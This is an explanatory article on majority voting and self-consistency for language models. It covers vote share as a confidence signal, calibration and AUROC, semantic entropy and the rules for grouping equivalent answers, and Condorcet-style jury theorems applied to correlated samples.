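# Majority voting and agreement between samples as evidence that an AI answer is correct

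## Sampling, voting and the claim that agreement signals correctness

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes its answer one small piece at a time. Most systems built on such models choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers use this variation by asking the model the same question many times and returning the most common final answer. People usually call this majority voting, although the exact term is plurality voting, because the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

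Counting the votes also gives the fraction of samples that produced the winning answer. Researchers call this the vote share, or agreement, and many treat it as a measure of confidence because an answer that nine samples in ten give seems more likely to be correct than one that four in ten give. It can be calculated from the samples alone, without an answer key, which makes it attractive for questions whose answers nobody has checked.

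### Why one question gets several answers

Language models work in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2, while the probability of the lowest-scoring token rises from 0.001 at T = 0.5 to 0.079 at T = 2.

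In sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, and the result is called the greedy answer. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server processes many users' requests in shared batches, and the make-up of the batch slightly shifts the scores, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

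The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a single different token can change everything after it. This matters most with chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers, because a worked solution can diverge at dozens or hundreds of points. Two samples may use different methods and still reach the same number, or use the same method and reach different numbers because one contains an arithmetic error.

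For a given question, the total probability of each possible final answer is the sum of the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that ends in it. A sample is one draw from this distribution, and the modal answer is the one with the highest total. The greedy answer can differ from the modal answer because greedy decoding follows a single chain, and a likely opening may lead to an answer that few other chains reach.

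### Self-consistency decoding on a small example

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the voting method its name and usual form in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompt the model for a chain of thought, sample several chains instead of decoding one greedily, and return the most common final answer.

Take an invented question. Pens come in packs of six at $4 a pack. Mara needs 40 pens and pays with a $50 note; how much change does she get? She has to buy seven packs for $28, so the answer is $22. Suppose that ten samples come out like this:

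| Final answer | Samples | How the chains got there |
|---|---|---|
| $22 | 6 | Seven packs; some divide and round up, others count 6, 12, 18 and so on to 42 |
| $26 | 2 | Round down to six packs, $24 |
| $23.33 | 1 | Price 40 single pens at two-thirds of a dollar |
| $28 | 1 | Stop at the cost and forget the change |

The procedure discards the reasoning and keeps the ten final answers. The most common answer is $22, with a vote share of 0.6. If the greedy chain rounded down, its answer would be $26 and the vote would correct it. However, each answer counts equally whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. A chain that reached $22 through two cancelling mistakes would count as much as any other, and Wang and colleagues did see chains that reached a correct answer through inaccurate facts.

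Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how likely the model is to give an answer. If its true probability of answering $22 were exactly 0.6, about 90% of ten-sample batches would contain between four and eight votes for $22. More samples narrow the range. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random draws) of the model's answer distribution. In its experiments, the vote matched the most common answer in a very large sample more often as the number of samples grew, approaching 100%. The method is limited because, with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer whether or not it is correct.

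### Choosing an answer and measuring confidence

People use majority voting both to choose an answer and to measure confidence in it. Choosing an answer this way requires only that the most common answer be correct more often than the greedy answer, or whatever else the developer would have returned. The winner's share of the votes doesn't matter for this purpose, whether it is 0.3 or 0.95. For vote share to measure confidence, answers with a high share must be correct more often than answers with a low share across many questions.

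Voting can improve a model's accuracy even when vote share doesn't help identify which answers are correct. For example, voting might raise accuracy from 60% to 70% while wrong winning answers have the same distribution of vote shares as right ones. Vote share can also be useful when voting is no more accurate than greedy decoding, because low shares can still identify the answers that a person should check.

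The case for treating agreement as confidence starts from the idea that when a model has no firm basis for an answer, random variation in sampling will lead its chains of reasoning to different answers. When the chains agree, something more stable than chance presumably produced the answer. Wang and colleagues compare this to how people gain confidence in an answer when several ways of thinking lead to it.

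All of this assumes that wrong answers vary more than right ones. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but textbooks have since repeated it as the standard explanation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes incorrect reasoning paths as likely to be diverse and to produce random errors, and Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls errors "typically idiosyncratic".

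Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the premise. Let the correct answer have a probability of 0.3, and let ten different wrong answers have 0.07 each. The correct answer wins easily, although the model is wrong 70% of the time. Now gather the errors so that one wrong answer has 0.4. That answer wins, and further samples only make its victory more certain. (The jury theorems, a family of results about group votes, state exactly when more votes help.)

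Agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is correct only to the extent that correct answers produce it more often than wrong ones do. Suppose the plurality answer is correct on 60 of 100 questions, and call agreement high when at least eight samples in ten give the same answer. If 70% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones have high agreement, that makes 42 correct and 8 wrong, so a high-agreement answer is correct 84% of the time. If 70% of the wrong answers also have high agreement, there are 42 correct and 28 wrong, so a high-agreement answer is correct 60% of the time, the same rate as for all 100 questions.

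### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues, then at Google Research, tested the method on four language models of the time, one of them in two versions, with questions in arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. For comparison they used greedy decoding with the same chain-of-thought prompts, which for arithmetic contained eight worked examples. They sampled 40 chains per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. They did no fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote improved on the greedy answer for every model:

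| Model | Greedy answer, % correct | Vote of 40 samples, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Voting improved accuracy in nearly every case on the other benchmarks, but by widely varying amounts. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, LaMDA rose from 38.9% to 53.3% and PaLM from 79.0% to 86.6%, while on CommonsenseQA PaLM rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Among the exceptions, UL2 scored 0.0% with and without voting on a task of joining the last letters of four words, and went from 50.4% to 50.5% on tracking whether a coin was heads or tails. Voting cannot recover an answer that the model almost never produces, and it does not help when the samples are no better than chance.

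Most of the improvement from voting came within the first five or ten samples. Sampling alone did not help. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2 was correct 19.7% of the time with a single sample, 23.6% with greedy decoding and 24.9% with a vote of five samples. The improvement seems to have come from variety in the reasoning. When the researchers gave LaMDA the same worked examples in 40 different orders, decoded greedily and took the vote, it scored only 19.2% on GSM8K, against 27.7% for a vote of 40 samples from one prompt. When they had LaMDA write bare equations instead of sentences, the vote added only 1.5 points, which they attributed to the short chains leaving less room to differ.

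In a side experiment, the team weighted each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the chain behind it, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. The weighting did not help because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains, so any signal of correctness had to come from how many chains reached the same answer.

Wang and colleagues discuss agreement as a sign of confidence in one short passage and one plot. The plot compares consistency, the percentage of samples that agree with the winning answer, with accuracy on GSM8K. They describe the two as highly correlated and propose low consistency as a sign that the model has low confidence, giving it some ability to "know when it doesn't know". This evidence is suggestive but narrow. It comes from a single benchmark of school arithmetic, where a wrong chain of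 reasoning can end in almost any number, so the premise that wrong answers scatter is most plausible for this kind of question.

These benchmarks are now much less useful for telling models apart. In 2022, one model with voting already scored 100.0% on MultiArith, a simpler arithmetic set. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, put leading models at about 95% on GSM8K and judged about 5% of its questions to be faulty. They found that some of the remaining errors were real mistakes, so the models had not completely mastered the material. But when a model is nearly always right, there are few wrong answers for voting to correct or for vote shares to flag, so studies of agreement have had to move to harder questions.

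### Calibration, AUROC and the later benchmarks

Researchers judge a confidence signal by two standards, one of which is calibration. A signal is well calibrated if its confidence matches the observed fraction of correct answers, so about 80% of answers with a vote share of 0.8 should be correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) plots accuracy against vote share, and some of the models in its audit fall well short of the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

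AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers have vote shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. Five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A tied pair counts as half, and ties are common with ten samples because vote shares can only differ in steps of 0.1.

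A confidence signal can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving a set of well-calibrated vote shares leaves their AUROC unchanged but makes them badly calibrated. A signal that gives 0.7 to every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Confidence that models state in words shows a milder form of this mismatch. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate, but all eight models were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and reached 59.6 for another model.

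Four benchmarks recur in the later work on agreement:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems with a numerical answer. Its test split of 1,319 problems remains in use, for instance in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger set of competition mathematics. Vendrow and colleagues reported scores above 90% on MATH by early 2025.
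- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options.

What a vote share means depends on how many answers are possible. On AIME, wrong chains can scatter over hundreds of numbers. GPQA Diamond questions have only three wrong options, and ten samples spread over four options always give at least one of them three or more votes, even if the model is guessing.

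## When two answers count as the same answer

To count votes, an evaluator first needs a rule for deciding which answers are the same. Applying a different rule to the same samples can change the vote share, and sometimes the winner.

Suppose a model answers the question "When did the bridge open?" ten times. The answer is "1937" in four samples, "May 1937" in three, "27 May 1937" in one and "1936" in two.

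| Two answers match if | Sizes of the groups | Vote share |
|---|---|---|
| their text is identical | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 |
| each one implies the other | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 |
| they name the same year | 8, 2 | 0.8 |
| their years differ by at most one | 10 | 1.0 |

Mutual implication keeps "May 1937" and "1937" apart, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. Someone who reads vote share as confidence could get 0.4 or 1.0 from the same ten answers, depending on the rule for grouping them. The right rule depends on what the person asking wants to know. If the question is about the year, eight samples agree, but if it is about the day, only one gives a complete answer. The one-year tolerance might suit a rough estimate, but it groups 1936 with 1937 when at most one of them is right, and someone still has to decide which to return.

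### Strings, numbers and option letters

Exact string matching works when the prompt forces every sample into a fixed format. Otherwise it can split the votes for the correct answer and let a wrong one win. If five samples give a probability as "0.5", "1/2", "50%", "0.25" and "0.25", then 0.25 wins with two votes. Converting everything to decimals gives 0.5 three votes.

For this reason, evaluators of mathematical questions usually normalise answers before comparing their values, using software to extract the final answer and remove formatting. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, used a text-search pattern to do this on GSM8K and an existing answer parser on MATH. Evaluators also need a policy for samples that contain no answer the software can read. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*,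 mark unreadable answers with a separate symbol and exclude them from the majority vote. This can raise the leading answer's vote share considerably. If five samples say A, one says B and four are unreadable, A has 0.5 of all samples but 0.83 of the readable ones.

The options in a multiple-choice question already group the possible answers. Two samples that choose C match even if their reasoning differs, so the evaluator only has to compare letters.

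### Mutual entailment

Free-form answers have to be compared by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as the same if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. It tests this with a language-inference model, a small model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. An answer like "Paris" makes no claim on its own, so the paper attaches the question to each answer before comparing them.

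The software goes through the samples in order, and the first answer starts a group. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, and the answer joins a group if the two entail each other. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 of these two-way comparisons.

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 samples by hand on each of two question sets. The inference model was right about 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical mixtures of words from the passage, and the inference model's accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 judgements. At high temperatures on CoQA, their uncertainty measure did worse than one that ignored meaning.

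### Semantic entropy

That measure is semantic entropy. Entropy describes how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes, and semantic entropy applies it to groups of answers with the same meaning. The procedure has three steps: sample several answers, group them by mutual entailment, and compute

SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c, which Kuhn and colleagues obtain by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in it. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

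Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities of their models' answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore also use a discrete version, in which p(c) is the fraction of samples in the group. The bridge answers then have an entropy of 1.28 under mutual entailment, 0.50 when grouped by year and 0 with the one-year tolerance. Unlike vote share, entropy depends on how the losing votes are spread. Ten samples split 6–4 and ten split 6–1–1–1–1 both have a vote share of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. Entropy estimated from a few samples tends to be too low. Sakai and colleagues correct for this by adding (K − 1)/(2M), where K is the number of groups and M the number of samples. With four groups in ten samples, the correction is 0.15.

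Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the model's ten samples contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.79 for the number of distinct meanings alone. On CoQA the figures were 0.77 and 0.66. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.698 for a method that prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true. They aim to detect only confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested errors that a model repeated in every sample, and semantic entropy often did no better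 than chance.

Results on other tasks can be much weaker. *BEACON* (2026) combines many signals to detect false answers. Semantic entropy was the most useful of them, but had an AUROC of only 0.5951 on its own. The models and questions differ from Farquhar's, so the gap may have little to do with grouping.

Grouping causes some of the mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues report a case much like the bridge question. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The software put the two dates in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation.

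When Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) applied semantic entropy to women's health, grouping by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases. Semantic entropy still reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own text). Its AUROC was 0.97 when clinical experts validated the results. The software may put paraphrases in separate groups about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. That would make vote shares too low for both but preserve much of the ranking, which is all that AUROC measures.

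### Asking a language model whether answers match

A general-purpose language model can replace the inference model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their main experiments because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The evaluator can also state in the prompt which differences to ignore. *D-Mem* (2026) prompts a model to look for a majority among three answers, treating "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as a match, and then to copy one answer from the majority group word for word. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a prompt for science problems that allows for rounding and units, so 6.69 matches 6.7.

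These instructions can make the rule much looser than mutual entailment. In *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, the prompt groups answers that name the same drug or drug class. That could suit a question about the general approach to treatment but not one about a prescription. The study calls such grouping "inherently underdetermined" because several ways of dividing the answers can be valid. It did not validate its groups on a large scale.

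### Comparing what programs do

Two programs can share almost no text and do the same thing. When the samples are programs, the evaluator can run them all on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs. A program from the largest group becomes the answer. Identical outputs don't prove that two programs are equivalent, though. Programs to sort a list could agree on every test list and differ on an empty one, so some developers generate extra test inputs to separate them. (Execution can also produce answers that no sample stated.)

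Chen and colleagues compared two rules for matching outputs on ARCADE, a set of Python data science tasks. Voting with exact matches solved 29.8% of the tasks, and voting with a fuzzy rule that tolerated some differences in the output solved 30.3%. The candidate programs were the same, so the half-point difference comes from the matching rule. Greedy decoding, without voting, solved 26.0%, so on this test voting made a much larger difference than the choice between the two rules.

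### Universal self-consistency

Chen and colleagues also proposed a method that forms no groups. In universal self-consistency, the software puts all the sampled responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. With eight samples per question, the model's choice was about as accurate as a vote on grouped answers:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy answer, % correct | Vote on grouped answers, % correct | Model's selection, % correct |
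|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, MATH | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 |

The method also works when no two responses give the same answer. One question asked for a list of names, and every response gave a different list. The model selected the response whose names appeared most often in the others. On TruthfulQA, a test of open-ended questions, using the method raised PaLM 2-L's share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%, as scored by another model.

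The order of the responses in the prompt made little difference, but accuracy on GSM8K fell when the researchers went from eight responses to 16. They suggest this is because the model counts imperfectly and handles long prompts less well, which isn't a problem for a vote. Universal self-consistency also returns a response without a vote share, so it can help a developer choose an answer but doesn't measure confidence in it.

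### Matches that do not carry over

Sorting answers into groups assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Looser rules break this assumption. For short answers about biographical facts, Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as a match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under that rule the bridge answers have a vote share of 0.8, the same as when they are grouped by year. But "May 1937" and "June 1937" both match "1937" and contradict each other. If "1937" comes first in the list, all three end up in one group. If "May 1937" comes first, "1937" joins it and "June 1937" goes into a separate group.

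Mutual entailment has the same weakness in practice because the inference model makes errors. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may depend on the order of comparison, although they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the results. Researchers have dealt with it in different ways:

- *HEDGE* (2025) merges every chain of linked answers into one group, which removes the effect of order. The two ends of a chain may not match each other, so it adds a filter for contradictions.
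- *Sample then Identify* (2024) scores each response by its matches and normalises the scores, since they need not add up to one. In the three-answer example, "1937" matches all three answers, counting itself, and each of the others matches two, which gives scores of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.
- Some later versions of semantic entropy, which Sakai and colleagues survey, use degrees of similarity between answers and so need no hard groups.

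### Long answers and refusals

If two biographies agree on nine facts and disagree on a tenth, neither entails the other, so a strict rule treats them as different answers. With long enough texts, every sample forms its own group. Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies written by GPT-4 into single factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. They tested this method on 150 claims, 45 of them false, about 21 people. It detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Badly targeted questions caused most of the errors.

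*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a shorter method, which classifies 25 new samples by whether they support, contradict or don't address a single claim, then computes the entropy over these three groups. If half the samples support the claim, the entropy is the same whether the other half contradict it or don't address it. The entropy is also zero whether all 25 samples support the claim or all contradict it.

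Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model declines to answer in all ten samples, the refusals form a single group and the entropy is zero, which would normally indicate certainty. Dropping refusals can also make the model look more certain than it is. If seven samples refuse and the other three agree, the vote share among the remaining answers is 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

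### Graders that share the model's misconceptions

A model that compares two answers is supposed to ignore whether they are true. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could do this. It replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked each model whether a candidate answer matched the reference. With random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the candidates matched, so a grader that always gave the same verdict would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Graders often rejected candidates that matched the wrong reference, and the loss of accuracy was especially large on these. The loss nearly vanished when the wrong reference was the answer the grader itself would have given.

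Lee and colleagues studied grading against a reference, but the same fault could distort the grouping of samples. If a grader rejects matches between answers it judges false, it would count repeats of a wrong answer as different answers, and that answer's vote share would be too low.

The danger is different when a model grades its own samples. If its usual answer to a question is wrong, it may mark a rare correct sample wrong even though that sample matches the reference. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* uses this kind of self-grading and lists it as a limitation. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each grouped their own 15 answers to every question, but a medical student judged whether the answers were correct and passed uncertain cases to two radiologists.

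## Jury theorems and votes drawn from a single model

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how often the majority of a jury reaches the right verdict. His result explains how a majority vote can be accurate even when the individual voters are mediocre. It rests on two premises, which samples from a language model only partly meet.

### Condorcet's theorem

When an odd number of voters choose between two possible answers, the majority is more likely to be correct than a single voter under two assumptions. The first, competence, is that each voter has the same probability p of being correct, and p is above one half. The second, independence, is that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy also rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

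Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove this by adding voters two at a time. Two new voters can change the result only if the group was one vote away from changing it. If the correct answer led by one vote, it loses the lead when both newcomers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². If it trailed by one vote, it takes the lead when both are right, which has probability p². With n = 2m + 1 voters to begin with, the net change in the majority's accuracy is

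P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) · (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters from n. Everything here is positive except possibly the last factor, so extra voters help when p is above one half and do harm when it is below.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding voters improves accuracy slowly when each is right only slightly more than half the time. At 51%, a majority of 101 is right about 58% of the time.

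Shteingart and colleagues also prove that if both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors than a simple majority.

### More than two answers

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). In their version, voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

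If each voter has a 0.3 probability of choosing the correct answer, a large group will nearly always pick it when seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, but will nearly always miss it when one wrong answer has a probability of 0.4.

The number of votes needed depends on the lead of the most probable answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, bound the probability that n independent votes fail to return that answer:

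P(miss) ≤ Σ_j [1 − (√p* − √p_j)²]^n

Here p* is the probability of the leading answer, and the sum runs over its rivals. If the leading answer has probability 0.3 and seven rivals have 0.1 each, the bound falls below 5% at 90 votes. A cruder bound in the same paper, which uses only the gap between the top two answers, requires 248. Both are upper limits, so fewer votes may be enough.

In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) also use the bound to limit the correct answer's chance of winning when a wrong answer is more likely. If each vote has a probability of 0.3 of going to the correct answer and 0.4 of going to a particular wrong one, the probability that the correct answer wins is at most 49% after 100 votes and less than 0.1% after 1,000.

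Some versions of the theorem add an assumption about the wrong answers. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, assume that voters choose each wrong answer equally often. A voter then only has to beat random guessing, which on a four-option question means being right more than 25% of the time. Without that assumption, beating random guessing isn't enough. If each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.3 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15, a large group gets the question wrong.

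The rule for matching answers also affects whether more votes help. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that grouping equivalent answers can raise the correct answer's share above one half, so that further votes reduce errors instead of reinforcing them.

### When one model casts every vote

Samples from a language model satisfy the independence premise on any single question. Each run starts from the same prompt and makes its own random draws, so one sample's answer does not change the probabilities for the next unless the model can read its earlier answers. The samples also all have the same probability of being correct.

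The theorem also requires the correct answer to be the most probable one, and sampling does nothing to ensure this. The vote converges to the answer the model is most likely to give. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe this answer as optimal relative to the model, because it is the best prediction of what the model will answer if asked again. Whether it is true depends on what the model has already learned.

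Drawing many samples doesn't guarantee accuracy. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 samples from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, for each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. They split the samples into 16 groups of eight, took the most common answer in each group, and then took a vote among the groups. The final answer was correct on 40.7% of the questions.

Across a set of questions, the independence premise fails. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its samples on a yes/no test. It is tempting to put 0.6 into Condorcet's theorem and expect 98% from 101 votes, but that follows only if the model has a 0.6 chance on every question. The same average can hide very different mixtures:

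| Probability of a correct sample, for 100 questions | 1 vote, % correct | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on all 100 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 97.9 |
| 0.90 on 60 and 0.15 on 40 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.75 on 75 and 0.15 on 25 | 60.0 | 67.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

With unlimited votes, the model gets every question on which its chance is above one half and loses every question on which it is below. Accuracy therefore ends at the percentage of questions on which the correct answer is the modal one. That is 60% for the mixture of 0.90 and 0.15, so voting gains nothing there, and 75% for the mixture of 0.75 and 0.15. (Other mixtures end below the accuracy of a single sample.)

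After five votes, the mixture of 0.75 and 0.15 gives almost the same accuracy as a model with a 0.60 chance of being right on every question. A developer who saw accuracy rise from 60% to 68% couldn't tell whether it would level off at 75% or keep rising towards 100% with more votes.

Extra samples matter most when the two most likely answers are close in probability. Li and Long derive the best way to divide a fixed number of samples among questions, assuming the developer knows every question's answer probabilities. This allocation gives few samples to questions with one clearly most likely answer, many to questions where the top two are close, and only the minimum to questions where a wrong answer is most likely.

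In practice, the developer has to estimate the probabilities from a first batch of samples. Li and Long tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, using the estimates to decide how many samples each question got. With an average of nine samples per question, the method made 42 errors on the 659 calibration problems, compared with 44 when every problem got nine samples. With an average of five, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for an equal split. The method helped little at best, perhaps because a few samples are a poor guide to which votes will be close.

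### Correlation and the effective number of votes

A correlation can describe the mixtures in the table. Suppose a question is drawn at random from the set. Let X_i be 1 if sample i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the average accuracy over all questions. Each X_i has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between X_i and X_j for any two different samples on the same question.

The fraction of correct votes is the average of the n values of X_i. Its variance has n terms for the individual samples and n(n − 1) terms for the ordered pairs:

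Var = [n · p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the votes were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes in n samples is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This equals n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows with ρ fixed above zero, it approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, no number of samples is worth more than four independent votes by this measure.

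For one model, the correlation comes entirely from differences between questions. Samples are independent once the question is fixed, so two samples vary together only because some questions are easier for the model than others. That gives

ρ = Var(p_q) / [p(1 − p)]

where p_q is the probability of a correct sample on question q. For the mixture of 0.90 and 0.15, the variance of p_q is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. Dividing by 0.24 gives a correlation of 0.56, and ten samples are worth 1.65 independent votes. For the mixture of 0.75 and 0.15, the correlation is 0.28 and ten samples are worth 2.8 votes. Going from ten samples to 40 raises these figures only to 1.7 and 3.3.

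The same samples can look independent or heavily correlated, depending on what someone wants to estimate. If they want to find the model's most common answer to one question, 40 samples count as 40 independent observations. But 40 samples of one question reveal very little about how often the model is right across a whole subject, and asking 40 different questions is a better way to estimate that.

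The effective number of votes describes the spread of the vote but doesn't determine its accuracy. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is 0.967 on half the questions and 0.233 on the other half. Its average accuracy and correlation are again 0.60 and 0.56, yet unlimited voting ends at 50% accuracy, compared with 60% for the mixture of 0.90 and 0.15. A developer needs to know on how many questions the model's chance is above one half, and an average correlation doesn't show that.

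### Theorems for dependent votes

Political scientists studied the same problem in human voters, whose votes are correlated because they read the same newspapers and listen to the same speeches. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), Krishna Ladha showed that a majority can still be right more often than a single voter when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation between pairs of votes is low enough.

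A majority can be more accurate than its best member even when the votes aren't independent. Lefort and colleagues add to their theorem the claim that it should do no better in that case, but this doesn't follow. Suppose three voters each get a different third of the questions wrong. Each is right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is always right because no two voters err on the same question. These votes are negatively correlated, but voting can also help when the correlation is positive. In the mixture of 0.75 and 0.15, it raises accuracy from 60% to 75%.

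A vote that fails to improve accuracy is weak evidence that the voters aren't independent. Lefort and colleagues took votes among several models that classified the tone of financial news, found no real improvement, and inferred that the models weren't independent. But their theorem also assumes that the models are equally accurate and that their errors are evenly spread, and a violation of either assumption could explain the result.

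In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann traced the dependence between votes to common causes, such as a misleading witness heard by all the jurors. They call everything that affects all the voters at once the problem, and they assume that votes are independent only given the problem. Competence then varies from one problem to another. They replace Condorcet's premise with a tendency to competence, meaning that a competence somewhat above one half is at least as likely as one equally far below it.

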